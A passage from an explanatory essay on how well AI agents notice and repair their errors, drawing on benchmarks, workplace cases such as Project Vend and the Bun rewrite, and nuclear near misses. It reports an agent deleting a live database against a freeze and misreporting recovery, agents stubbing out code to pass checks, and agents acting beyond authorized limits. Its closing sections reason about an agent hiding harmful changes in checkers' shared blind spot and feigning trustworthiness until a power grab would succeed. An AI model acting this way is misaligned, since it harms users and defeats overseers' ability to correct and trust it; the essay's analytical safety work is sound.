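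Zhao doesn't claim that agents actually get worse as they go. The calculation assumes that tasks of every length have the same mix of difficulty and that a long task behaves like a longer version of a short one, and METR's data can't confirm either assumption. In METR's second release, the result depended on how researchers had obtained the human times. Nguyen and Fithian found that an agent's attempts at a task all had the same outcome 83 percent of the time, while independent attempts would have agreed about 60 percent of the time. This agreement might just mean that human time is a poor guide to difficulty, so that some one-hour tasks are easy for an agent and others impossible. Researchers would have to give agents the same task at several lengths to separate these explanations.

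This method is hard to apply to people because a person who repeats a task remembers the first attempt. So 0.37 and 0.6 are both lower limits, and the true values might be in the reverse order. People may well correct themselves better than agents on long tasks, but METR's curves are weak evidence that they do.

### Newer models

By early 2026, any human advantage in METR's data had become hard to find. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, an analysis posted online, looks for the task length beyond which people outperform each model. GPT-5's 50 percent horizon was 137 minutes, compared with 98 for METR's human participants, and it was more reliable than them on tasks of up to about four and a half hours. People did better on longer tasks because their success rate fell more slowly as tasks got longer.

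The success rate of Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, fell with task length almost as slowly as people's. Each doubling of task length lowered the logarithm of the odds of success by 0.38 for people, 0.40 for Opus 4.5 and 0.58 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Because the curves for people and Opus 4.5 were almost parallel, the calculated task length at which people would overtake it was 444 billion minutes (more than 800,000 years), compared with 440 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. According to the analysis, the 444 billion figure should not be taken seriously. If people could do half of the 16-hour tasks, instead of the 22 percent that METR's curve implies, they would overtake Opus 4.5 at 36 minutes.

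Hamilton's method gave a different result for the same model. In a February 2026 update, he found that GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 had reached roughly the human time scale but still had a higher k than people. This puzzled Ord, who had expected Opus 4.5 to have a k closer to that of people because its 50 percent horizon was excellent and its 80 percent horizon only average. He suspects that the data for any single model are too noisy. METR estimated Opus 4.5's 50 percent horizon at 4 hours and 49 minutes, with a 95 percent confidence interval from under 2 hours to over 20.

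Later models have been harder to compare, partly because METR has few tasks long enough to challenge them, and partly because cheating can change a model's estimated horizon many times over, as it did for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Whether one error leads to another

Controlled experiments can show directly whether an agent becomes more or less reliable as it works. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) designed a task so simple that planning and knowledge hardly matter. They gave a model a list of common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. At each turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total.

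Almost all the models Sinha and colleagues tested got the first turn right nearly every time. But even the best model in this first experiment, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. The models also became more likely to make new errors as the task went on. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even when that total was wrong, so the increase was not just old errors carried forward.

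To find the cause, they replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones containing a chosen share of errors. When all the invented answers were correct, accuracy at the hundredth turn was somewhat lower than at the start, probably because the text had become long. The more errors they included, the further accuracy fell. They call this effect self-conditioning. Their explanation is that language models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of errors is most likely to continue with another error.

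Larger models handled long text better, but errors in the text affected them no less. Telling models to check their answers did not fully solve the problem. In this case, more capable models were not more self-correcting, even though every model could add two numbers.

Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on did not have this problem. They were as accurate at the hundredth turn after a record of only wrong answers as after a perfect one. Their reasoning never referred to their earlier answers, which may be why those answers did not mislead them. Ignoring earlier answers works when a model can recalculate a total from the beginning, but an agent halfway through repairing a program has to build on its earlier work, so it can't avoid the problem this way.

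Sinha and colleagues contrast this with people, who usually get better at a task with practice, but they did not test any people. Practice does help with simple, repeated work, but people who have misjudged a situation also build on their errors, as the operators at Three Mile Island did.

### Scattered and consistent failures

An agent can also look for its own mistakes by attempting a task several times and checking where the attempts disagree. This works only if its mistakes vary, because attempts that all contain the same mistake will agree.

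Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of each kind there is. They divide a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from one attempt to the next. If a model always picks the same wrong option on a multiple-choice question, its error is all bias. The researchers measured incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance. They gave models including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each.

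The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their errors became. Harder questions take longer, which could explain part of this. But even among attempts at the same question, the longer half had more scattered errors than the shorter half, though both halves were right about equally often.

Larger models in the Qwen3 family had less error from both bias and variance. Their remaining errors were more consistent on easy questions and more scattered on the hardest, although the trend on the hardest was noisy. A model can improve a lot and still become more incoherent, meaning that a larger share of its error comes from variance. For example, if its squared bias falls from 6 to 1 and its variance from 4 to 2, its total error falls from 10 to 3, but the share from variance rises from 40 to 67 percent.

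Scattered errors are easier to reduce than systematic ones. When the researchers averaged several of o4-mini's answers to the same question, the variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers, and the bias did not change. They point out that an agent acting in the world often can't do this, because it can't return everything to its starting state and try again. It could still compare several plans before acting, which would help when the variance comes from the planning.

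This can be true even though an agent's attempts at one of METR's tasks usually all succeed or all fail, because an agent can fail the same task eight times in eight different ways. For programming tasks, Hägele and colleagues recorded which of a program's tests each attempt passed, so they could detect differences that are lost when METR scores each attempt only as a success or failure.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI systems are more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. The evidence supports this fairly well for the tasks they studied. It is much weaker evidence about mistaken goals, because they chose tasks with clear right answers and believe that the training had not rewarded the wrong thing to any meaningful degree. An agent that had learned to want only a low storage bill would delete the firm's files on every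 attempt, and nearly all of its error would be bias. The researchers worry about this case themselves, and expect the error from rewarding the wrong thing to dominate as models become more capable, because the other parts of the error shrink and this part does not.

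## What agents at work have shown

In most of the tests described so far, researchers decided what counted as an error and checked every attempt for it. When an agent does a real job, its errors may go unnoticed until a customer complains, and by then it may have acted on them for days. Reports of real work are less exact than test results, but they can describe who noticed an error, how soon, and who repaired it.

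### A shop run by Claude

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The shop was a refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The model had to make a profit by stocking popular products, and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers, who were Anthropic employees. Staff from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, filled the shelves and acted as the wholesaler.

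The shop lost money. The shopkeeper found suppliers quickly and refused orders for harmful substances, but it had little business sense. When a customer offered 100 dollars for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs 15 dollars online, it replied only that it would keep the request in mind. When employees began ordering tungsten cubes, it quoted prices without looking up what the cubes cost, so it sold them at a loss. For a while it told customers to send payments to an account it had invented.

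People pointed out several of these errors, but this did not always help. One customer noted that the shop was selling Coke Zero for $3 next to a staff refrigerator where the same drink was free, but the shopkeeper changed nothing. An employee asked why it gave employees a 25 percent discount when they made up 99 percent of its customers. The shopkeeper called this an excellent point and, after further discussion, announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

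Someone else found this error, and the shopkeeper agreed with the criticism, but the fix did not last. Anthropic suspects that training as a helpful assistant made the model too willing to grant requests. Memory was also a problem, because the shop's full history was too long for the model to process at once, so it had to rely on notes. Better notes might have been enough if the model had forgotten its decision, but if it remembered the decision and gave in anyway, it needed firmer priorities more than knowledge.

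Its strangest error lasted about a day. On the afternoon of 31 March it referred to a conversation with someone named Sarah at Andon Labs, who did not exist. When a real employee pointed this out, it threatened to find another restocking service. The next morning it told customers it would deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees objected that a language model cannot wear clothes, and it tried to send many e-mails to Anthropic's security staff. Then it noticed it was April Fools' Day. Its notes recorded an invented meeting in which security staff explained that somebody had, as a joke, altered it to believe it was human. It gave employees this explanation and went back to work.

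Anthropic does not know what caused the episode or how it ended. The shopkeeper stopped claiming to be human, but it did so by accepting a false explanation.

The second report, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), came out in December and describes a much better business, with few losing weeks. Newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and then Sonnet 4.5, now ran the shop, which had expanded to New York and London. Anthropic had also improved the shopkeeper's tools, for example so that it always saw what it had paid for each item, and had instructed it to research prices and delivery times before answering a request. Anthropic counts these required checks, which resemble pilots' routine checks, among its most effective changes. Because Anthropic changed the model, the tools and the instructions, we can't tell from the results how much of the improvement came from better judgment.

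Adding a second agent as the shopkeeper's boss was less successful. Discounts fell by about 80 percent, but the boss approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. Anthropic says the two agents had many of the same blind spots, so their errors were correlated, as one would expect when both run on the same underlying model.

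When an engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, both agents were ready to go ahead. Another employee told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts, and the boss cancelled it. Few people know that law, so missing it was hardly a failure of common sense. The shopkeeper made a more foolish mistake when someone reported shoplifting. It tried to hire that person as a security officer for 10 dollars an hour, although it had no authority to employ anyone and the wage was below California's legal minimum. It backed down when a colleague pointed this out.

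In both cases the agents dropped the plan once somebody explained what was wrong with it, which suggests that the plan was mistaken, not the goal. Many employees were deliberately trying to trick the shopkeeper, so an ordinary shop would probably have had fewer such errors, but it would also have had fewer people ready to point them out.

### A deleted database

In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from Replit, a company whose software writes programs from requests in ordinary language. The agent deleted his live database even though he had ordered a freeze on all changes. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025).

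When Lemkin questioned the agent, it wrote that it had run commands without permission, violated explicit instructions, and panicked when its database queries returned nothing. The panic explanation may not be accurate, but the agent could state the rule it had broken.

The agent then made a second error by telling Lemkin that he could not restore the database by rolling back to an earlier version. The Stack points out that Replit's guide described a rollback that also reverses changes to databases, and that Lemkin seemed to believe the agent. He later recovered the data himself, and told Fortune that in hindsight he would have challenged the agent's account. An agent that wrongly reports damage as permanent can discourage people from trying to repair it.

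Lemkin also claimed that the agent tried to cover up the deletion by fabricating reports and user data (SFist, 2025). It is less clear whether the agent was trying to deceive him about the rollback. Lemkin thought it might have made up its answer or not known that recovery was possible.

Five days after Lemkin complained publicly, Fortune reported that Replit had begun automatically separating development databases from live ones. The company was also improving its rollback system and building a mode in which the agent could plan but not change anything. These measures do not depend on the agent's judgment. Keeping the live database out of the agent's reach protects the data whether the agent mistypes a name, makes a bad assumption or ignores an order.

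### Criticism that did not change the plan

Weak research can look finished, which makes it easier to overlook than a missing database. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) studied how agents handle such research, using the central questions of two papers that were under submission to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and not yet public. Some of each paper's authors also took part in the study. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other sought a way to detect when a model that works with tables is given data that differ from the data it has learned to handle.

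For each question, an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, 3,000 dollars' worth of access to the model, and rented processors for experiments. The papers' original authors then graded its work as they would a conference submission.

The agents did all the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the eleven collaborators who made a prediction had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not resolve. Kirgis and colleagues also found five cases in which a helper agent had invented or misreported results. The lead agent, which had been told to double-check its helpers, caught the problem every time, and none of the false results reached the final papers.

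But the original authors clearly rejected both papers, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had begun with reasonable ideas, similar to the authors' own, but abandoned them after small tests on narrow or artificial data. In the persona project, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. In the other, the agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, then wrote a paper arguing that the kind of detector it had been looking for could not exist. One original author called this conclusion "a huge leap".

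An AI reviewer had already made much the same objection. The agents could send drafts to a copy of the model that saw only the finished paper, and to outside AI reviewing services. The copy never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds, and it raised many of the problems that the authors later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of fixing the research. Neither started again with a new approach, although both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

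The reviews were milder than the authors' verdicts and listed the most damaging flaws among many minor ones, so the agents gave major and minor flaws similar weight. Because both papers were bad, the study can't show whether the AI reviewers would have recognized a good one.

The study covered only two questions, so its results may not apply to other research. The original authors knew that an AI system had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach. The agents could not decline to write a paper, which may have encouraged them to publish a negative result. A fault in their software forced repeated restarts, and they lost some of what they had learned each time. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, they saw many of the same failures, although this agent spent its entire model budget in just over two days.

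### A million checks and one engineer

Agents did much better on a job that came with thousands of tests. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner used an unreleased version of Claude Fable 5 to translate Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript software. The original was 535,496 lines of code in the programming language Zig, and he moved it to Rust, which prevents some common memory errors. Sumner created Bun and works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025.

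In May 2026, up to 64 agents at a time worked for 11 days under Sumner's supervision to rewrite Bun in Rust, and the new version passed all of Bun's tests. The work would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's usual prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the program well would have needed about a year. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* suggests that rewrites by people often take 18 months or more because the old program keeps changing.

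The agents had several ways to find their errors. For each agent that wrote code, at least two others looked for faults. These reviewers saw only the changes, not the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. They caught some dangerous errors in code that looked plausible. Rust's compiler, which turns the code into a working program, then reported about 16,000 errors for the agents to fix. Finally, the agents ran Bun's test suite, which makes over a million individual checks. The suite is written in a third language, so the same tests worked for both versions. Two days after the first full run, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23.

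Copies of a model added nothing in the earlier debate experiments, but they seem to have helped here. Their information and instructions differed from the writers', and the compiler and tests could show whether a correction worked.

Sumner had to correct some errors in how the agents worked. About two minutes after he started the main translation, the agents began to interfere with one another's files, and he had their instructions changed to forbid the commands responsible. Later, when he wanted every part of the program to compile, the agents removed error messages by replacing faulty functions with empty placeholders. This resembles the cheating researchers have seen in tests of AI models. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and the problem stopped within a few hours. Like the experts at Toyota, he changed the process that had produced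 the errors so they would not recur. Before accepting the new version, he also made sure the tests had really run.

The tests still missed some errors. By July, Sumner knew of 19 faults that the translation had introduced, and his team had fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, a single line of the Zig version carried out a step and checked the result. Rust leaves that type of check out of released programs, so the step disappeared too. The version developers use to find faults still worked, which made the error easy to miss.

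Kelley (2026), Zig's creator, objects in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* that the tests had failed to catch many faults in the old code, and asks why they should be enough for a million new lines that, in his view, nobody had reviewed. Sumner says he read much of the code himself, side by side with the original, but one person could not have examined it all closely in 11 days. Kelley is right that passing the tests does not prove the code correct, and the 19 faults support him. Passing them is better evidence that the new program does what the old one did, which was the purpose of the translation.

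Some outside evidence suggests that the new version of Bun works. In July, Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, found it in his copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Many people were therefore already using it, although it was not yet an ordinary release.

The old program gave the agents a detailed standard of success before they started. The research agents had no such standard, and part of their job was to decide what would count as a good answer.

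### What published cases leave out

Nobody can calculate a failure rate from these cases, because they don't show how many jobs the agents did. People write about a deleted database because it is dramatic and a program rewritten in 11 days because it is impressive, but few write about a job that went as expected. Ten reports of an agent destroying a user's data would mean a failure rate of one in a million if the agent had done ten million jobs, but one in a thousand if it had done ten thousand. At the higher rate, few firms should trust it with anything important.

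The people reporting this evidence also have interests and views that may affect their accounts. The accounts of the shop and of Bun both come from Anthropic or its staff, and the company has an interest in showing that Claude can do such work. It did publish the shop's embarrassing failures, which is some reassurance. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI systems will soon improve themselves into a runaway superintelligence. They also warn that a developer could submit many AI-written papers to conferences and announce only the acceptances.

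Reports of an incident can differ even on basic facts. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an entry in an international database of AI incidents, describes Lemkin's loss as permanent, but Fortune reports that he recovered the data.

Other errors go undiscovered for some time. In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had taken unauthorized actions against other organizations' systems. OpenAI learned only in August that its agent had gained access to an Australian government portal in June. If a developer can take about two months to learn of such an event, there have probably been more incidents than those published.

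### When agents ask and people interrupt

Studies of ordinary use avoid some of these problems because they include work that went well. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions with agents from late 2025 and early 2026. It divides work with Claude Code into turns, which end when the agent finishes, the agent asks a question, or the user interrupts. Half of the turns ended within about 45 seconds, but by January 2026 the longest 0.1% lasted more than 45 minutes.

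New users interrupted Claude in about 5 percent of turns, and experienced users in about 9 percent. Experienced users also let it act without approving each step in over 40 percent of sessions, compared with about 20 percent for newer users. They seem to have shifted from checking every action beforehand to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. Interruptions did not always mean that Claude had made an error. Only 32 percent supplied missing technical information or a correction, and another 17 percent happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. If the 32 percent also holds for experienced users, they gave information or corrections in about 3 percent of turns.

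On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask questions more than twice as often as it did on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. In 35 percent of its stops it offered a choice between approaches, in 13 percent it asked about a vague or incomplete request, and in 11 percent it asked for approval before acting.

This is encouraging, because the off-switch game shows why an uncertain agent should ask. Anthropic cautions that Claude may ask at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that the product's features may explain some of the pattern. Counting questions also misses cases where an agent was wrong but saw no reason to ask, as when the storage agent assumed the backups were duplicates.

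Anthropic also examined 998,481 individual actions by agents that its customers had built. About 73 percent appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 0.8 percent, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible, such as sending an e-mail to a customer. Claude classified the actions, and it sometimes saw human involvement where there was none, so the true share of supervised actions is probably lower.

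People may approve fewer of agents' actions in future. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announces that, on several plans, an automated check will by default replace human approval of each action. It claims that in tests the check caught more dangerous commands than people did.

Nearly half of the actions in the earlier study were in software engineering, where a user can run a program to see whether it works. Anthropic says trust in agents could develop more slowly in law, medicine and finance, where checking an agent's work may take a lot of effort.

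## Whether agents with human-like common sense could still cause an existential catastrophe

Even if developers built agents that notice and repair their errors as well as people do, those agents might not be safe. People have common sense, yet they have come close to nuclear war by accident and have knowingly made weapons and viruses that could kill millions. Machines with the same common sense might do similar things.

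This argument accepts the first two steps of the common-sense claim and disputes only the third, that human-level self-correction is safe enough. Its strength depends on the role common sense played in the near misses, because common sense may have failed to prevent them but also ended some of them.

### A submarine and a false alarm

In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, four Soviet submarines sailed for Cuba, each with one nuclear torpedo. According to the National Security Archive (2012), a research institute that publishes declassified documents, their captains had spoken orders to use the torpedo if the Americans attacked and holed the submarine. The US Navy, which didn't know about these torpedoes, planned to drop harmless explosive charges to signal submarines to surface. The American government told the Soviet Foreign Ministry about the signal, but the submarine commanders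 say the message never reached them.

On 27 October American ships and aircraft were pursuing one of the four submarines, B-59, which had to surface at night to charge its batteries. Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, was on board and described the scene in a 1997 talk, published in English by the National Security Archive (2022). Aircraft flew 20 to 30 metres overhead, shone searchlights and fired more than 300 shells past the submarine. The lights blinded the captain, Valentin Savitsky, as he came up to the conning tower, and he could not understand what was happening. Arkhipov said the captain could have instinctively ordered a dive, and nobody would then have asked whether the aircraft was firing at the submarine or around it.

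Arkhipov did not say whether Savitsky had tried to use the nuclear torpedo, and other accounts conflict. *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots* (Mozgovoi, 2002) includes the recollections of Vadim Orlov, who led B-59's radio intercept unit. Orlov remembered Savitsky shouting that they would die but would sink all the Americans. In Orlov's account, Savitsky then controlled his anger, consulted Arkhipov and a political officer, and decided to surface.

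Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the four submarines, said in 2012 that the crisis came after B-59 had surfaced. In his version, Savitsky thought war had begun and called for the crew to dive urgently and prepare the nuclear torpedo. A signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway, so Savitsky couldn't get down quickly. Arkhipov saw that the Americans were signalling, not attacking, and called him back. The order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo. Neither Orlov nor Ketov witnessed the exchange on the tower, so it is uncertain how close Savitsky came to firing.

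The submarine's circumstances mattered at least as much as its captain's temper. In *New sources on the role of Soviet submarines*, Savranskaya (2005) concludes from interviews and declassified documents that unreliable communications and faulty equipment might more than once have led Soviet commanders to consider using nuclear weapons.

The other famous case occurred early on 26 September 1983, when a Soviet satellite system reported one missile coming from the United States, and then four more. Chatham House, a British institute for international affairs, reconstructs the incident mainly from interviews with the duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov. Data from other satellites agreed with the warning, and the computer gave it the highest reliability rating. This made Petrov suspicious, because he did not think the system could be so certain in those conditions. Radar had not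 confirmed the attack, and he thought a country starting a nuclear war would launch more than five missiles, from more than one base. Although he later put the odds that the attack was real at 50/50, he reported a false alarm. He was right, as sunlight reflecting onto the satellites' sensors had caused the warning.

Petrov used common sense to catch a machine's error, but he was an unusual person to have on duty. He was covering for a sick colleague that night. He had trained as an engineer and had spent several weeks removing faults from the main computer. Chatham House suggests that another officer might have questioned the warning less.

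It is disputed whether Petrov prevented a war. The alarm may have gone to the General Staff automatically, and at least three higher levels of command would have assessed it. Soviet plans probably called for waiting until American warheads had exploded on Soviet territory before firing back. If so, the worst immediate result of a mistake by him would have been an order putting the missile forces on readiness. Chatham House accepts that the Soviet Union probably did not plan to launch on a warning alone, but also writes that the false alarm could very easily have led to nuclear war. The more cautious view seems better supported, although nobody knows what frightened leaders would have done.

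Less than four weeks earlier, Soviet ground controllers had mistaken an off-course Korean airliner for an American spy plane. The fighter pilot who followed it reported flashing lights, which would be odd on a spy plane, but this did not alarm the controllers. He was ordered to fire, and all 269 people on board the airliner died. These controllers presumably had about as much common sense as Petrov.

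*Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis, Williams and colleagues, 2014) describes many other close calls since 1945. According to the Taipei Times (2014), the report lists 13 occasions since 1962 when nuclear weapons were nearly used, and concludes that individual decisions, often in disobedience of protocol, had "saved the day" several times. SGR's article about the report, also titled *Too Close for Comfort*, adds that people's misjudgements had caused some of the crises.

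The absence of any launch is weak evidence that people handle such crises well. If each of the 13 occasions had carried a 5 percent chance of nuclear use, there would still have been a 51 percent chance of getting through them all (0.95^13). If the risk had been 1 percent each time, because other safeguards remained, the chance of getting through them all would have been 88 percent. The record is too short to tell these two possibilities apart.

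### Dangers that people create knowingly

Unlike the near misses, which were errors, nuclear weapons were built on purpose. Mandel (2023) recounts in *Artificial General Intelligence, Existential Risk, and Human Risk Perception* that the United States developed them to gain a decisive advantage over its enemies in the Second World War, and then entered an arms race with the Soviet Union. Each government had an understandable reason for its choice, and some people think the weapons have prevented wars. Together, the two governments still created a danger that neither would have wanted.

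The philosopher Toby Ord, who proposed the half-life model of agents' success rates, gives an example from biology in *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024. Some scientists make existing viruses deadlier or more infectious to study them. Ord considers these scientists well-meaning, but says that germs have escaped from such laboratories much more often than people realize.

AI may be another example. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, who puts the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10 percent. Anthropic continues to develop more capable models. Hubinger may believe, reasonably, that the danger would be greater if people like him left the work to others.

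When each party makes the choice that is sensible for itself, the result can be terrible for all of them. Suppose ten firms can each save $10 million by skipping a safety test, and each skipped test adds one percentage point to the chance of an accident that would cost every firm $500 million. Skipping saves a firm $10 million and adds only $5 million to its own expected losses, so each firm skips. When all ten do this, each saves $10 million but faces an expected loss of $50 million.

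An AI agent that understood all this perfectly and faithfully served one of the firms might still advise that firm to skip the test. More common sense would help the agent predict what the other firms will do, but it would not give those firms a reason to cooperate. The firms could accept a regulator or make an agreement, as people sometimes do, and capable agents might help them negotiate the agreement.

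### Estimates of the risk

In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Ord gave his best guesses at the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years. He put it at 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war and climate change, 1 in 30 for pandemics, mainly engineered ones, and 1 in 10 for AI systems whose goals conflict with people's. He added 1 in 30 for unforeseen human-made dangers and 1 in 50 for several others combined, such as permanent dictatorship. His guesses for dangers that people might cause or worsen add up to about 19 percent, with more than half of that from AI. He put the risk from natural disasters such as asteroids far lower.

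If Ord is right, the main danger to humanity comes from beings with common sense and from what they build. But his numbers are judgements based partly on human folly, so they aren't independent evidence of it. In the book he warned that each could easily be three times too high or too low.

Ord did not publish new risk estimates in his 2024 talk, because he thought none had changed much. He said that nuclear risk had risen since the book, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and that climate risk had fallen. For AI, he saw both reassuring and worrying changes. He thought language models had been trained on so much human writing that the challenge was now to make them care about ethics rather than to teach them about it. They were also not inherently agents, so the scenario of a goal-driven machine seizing control did not directly apply to them, although he expected that people could build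 agents out of them. Companies have since done so, which makes this point less reassuring. He also worried that the largest technology companies had begun to race one another.

Mandel reports estimates from a 2023 forecasting study by Karger and colleagues. The participants included specialists in each kind of risk and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting short-term events.

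| Source | Event | From AI | From nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | Existential catastrophe within 100 years | 10% | 0.1% |
| Specialists (median) | Human extinction by 2100 | 3% | 0.55% |
| Superforecasters (median) | Human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 0.074% |

Ord's figures cover more than extinction, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. All three sources rate AI as the greater threat, but by very different margins. Ord's nuclear figure is low partly because he knows of no scientifically established way for a war with today's arsenals to kill everyone. The events of 1962 and 1983 therefore nearly led to a war that might have killed hundreds of millions of people, but probably wouldn't have caused human extinction.

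The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2026) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* that no such figures should be used in policy, because a probability has no authority by itself and these do not come from any validated model or method. Harford cites the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who called 10 percent "not unreasonable" but added that nobody knows how to make a sensible estimate.

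Harford sees more promise in forecasts of smaller disasters, because people can check those forecasts and may learn something from them about larger disasters. He describes a project in which automated forecasters estimate the chance that AI will cause losses of various sizes. They put the chance of AI killing about a billion people at less than 0.5 percent by 2030 and less than 5 percent by 2050.

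### What carries over to AI agents

An agent whose judgment in each situation was exactly as good as a person's could be much more or much less dangerous than that person, depending on where people deployed it.

The most obvious difference is speed. If Ketov's account is right, a blocked stairway gave Arkhipov time to call the captain back. An agent that controlled the torpedo directly could have sent the order within a fraction of a second. But Chatham House estimates that Soviet officers had 8 to 15 minutes to check a missile warning, and a fast agent might have used that time to compare far more data than Petrov could. Speed is therefore a danger mainly when the agent can act as fast as it thinks. A firm can easily delay an agent's actions, for example by making every deletion take effect a day later.

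Agents can also share faults more widely than people do. Suppose 10,000 people do the same job and each has a 1 percent chance of making a certain error today. About 100 of them will make it, and the other 9,900 can help to clean up. Now suppose 10,000 copies of one model do the job, with a 1 percent chance that some condition today will make every copy go wrong. The expected number of errors is still 100, but there will usually be none and occasionally 10,000. Hospitals and banks can cope with a steady trickle of errors much more easily than with their whole staff failing at once.

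Even if copies of an agent failed independently, having more of them would make a disaster more likely. An action with a one-in-a-million chance of disaster seems acceptable when a person takes it once. If agents take it a million times, the chance of at least one disaster is about 63 percent. Mandel points out that a machine with human-level intelligence would probably be able to copy itself, so its developers might not control how many copies there were.

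Petrov could not launch anything, which is the main reason to doubt that the world's fate depended on him. Savitsky had a nuclear torpedo and, according to the Archive, orders that let him decide whether to use it under certain conditions. The two men differed far more in their access to weapons than in their common sense. People can decide what an agent may access, but they will be tempted to allow more as agents become more useful. Some of OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents have also acted outside their authorized limits, as the companies disclosed in 2026.

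Whether anyone can reverse the error also matters. If Petrov had confirmed the attack, his superiors could still have discovered within minutes that no missiles were arriving, but nobody could have called back a torpedo after it was fired.

Agents would have some advantages over people. The crews of the four submarines worked in extreme heat, and one submariner's diary, published by the National Security Archive, describes a lack of fresh water and weight loss of 30 to 40 percent. An agent would not suffer from heat, hunger or fear, and its developers could test it on thousands of simulated false alarms before trusting it with a real one. Developers can also repair a fault in every copy of an agent at once, without the one-by-one retraining that a navy's captains need.

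### Checkers that share a blind spot

A second senior officer on B-59's tower saw the situation differently. An agent's developers might try to get the same protection by having several other agents check its work. How much this helps depends heavily on whether the checkers make the same errors.

Suppose each of three checkers misses 10 percent of dangerous faults. If their errors are independent, all three miss a given fault only 0.1 percent of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001). A firm might reasonably find this reassuring.

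Now suppose that half of each checker's misses come from a blind spot that all three share, perhaps because they learned from the same text. All three then miss the 5 percent of faults that fall into the blind spot. Each checker independently misses about one in 19 of the remaining faults, so only about 0.014 percent of all faults get past all three that way. Together they miss about 5 percent of faults, 50 times as many as before, even though each checker is as accurate as it was.

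| Checkers | Faults that all of them miss |
|---|---|
| Three independent checkers, each missing 10% | 0.1% |
| Three with a shared blind spot, each missing 10% | 5.0% |
| Ten with the same blind spot, each missing 10% | 5.0% |
| Three with a shared blind spot half the size, each missing 5% | 2.5% |
| Two with the original blind spot and one fully independent, each missing 10% | 0.5% |

Adding seven more checkers of the same kind barely changes the number of missed faults. Making all three existing checkers twice as good halves it, while replacing just one with an equally fallible checker that lacks the blind spot cuts it by about 90%. A developer with a limited budget can therefore gain more by using a different kind of checker than by improving the ones it has.

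Nobody has measured what share of their errors AI checkers generally have in common, and the figure of one half is only an illustration. People share blind spots too, as the results from groups of software inspectors suggested. But people differ in upbringing, training and recent experience, while copies of a model differ only in their instructions and what they are shown.

The calculation also assumes that faults occur at random. An agent that knew its checkers' blind spot and wanted to get harmful changes past them would put all of those changes there. The checkers would then miss every one, however well they performed on average.

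### Seeking power on purpose

An agent with perfect common sense could seek power deliberately, as some people do, rather than by mistake. Politicians who have overthrown democracies have often understood their fellow citizens very well, and used that understanding to choose whom to bribe and frighten. Telling them that people would object to the coup would not have changed their minds.

An agent could seek power without enjoying it, because many goals are easier to achieve with more resources and less interference. The agent that wants only a low storage bill could keep the bill low for longer if it controlled the firm's accounts and nobody could revoke its access. According to the orthogonality thesis, even a very intelligent agent could have such a goal.

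Common sense would affect when the agent tried to take control of the accounts. Suppose the agent values success at 100 points and would lose 50 points if the firm caught it trying and shut it down. If its chance of success is p, an attempt is worth 100p − 50(1 − p), which is positive only when p is above one third. Below that, the agent does its job and looks trustworthy. A foolish agent might overestimate its chances and try too early, which would at least warn people that something was wrong. Common sense would make these premature attempts rarer, so people would get fewer warnings.

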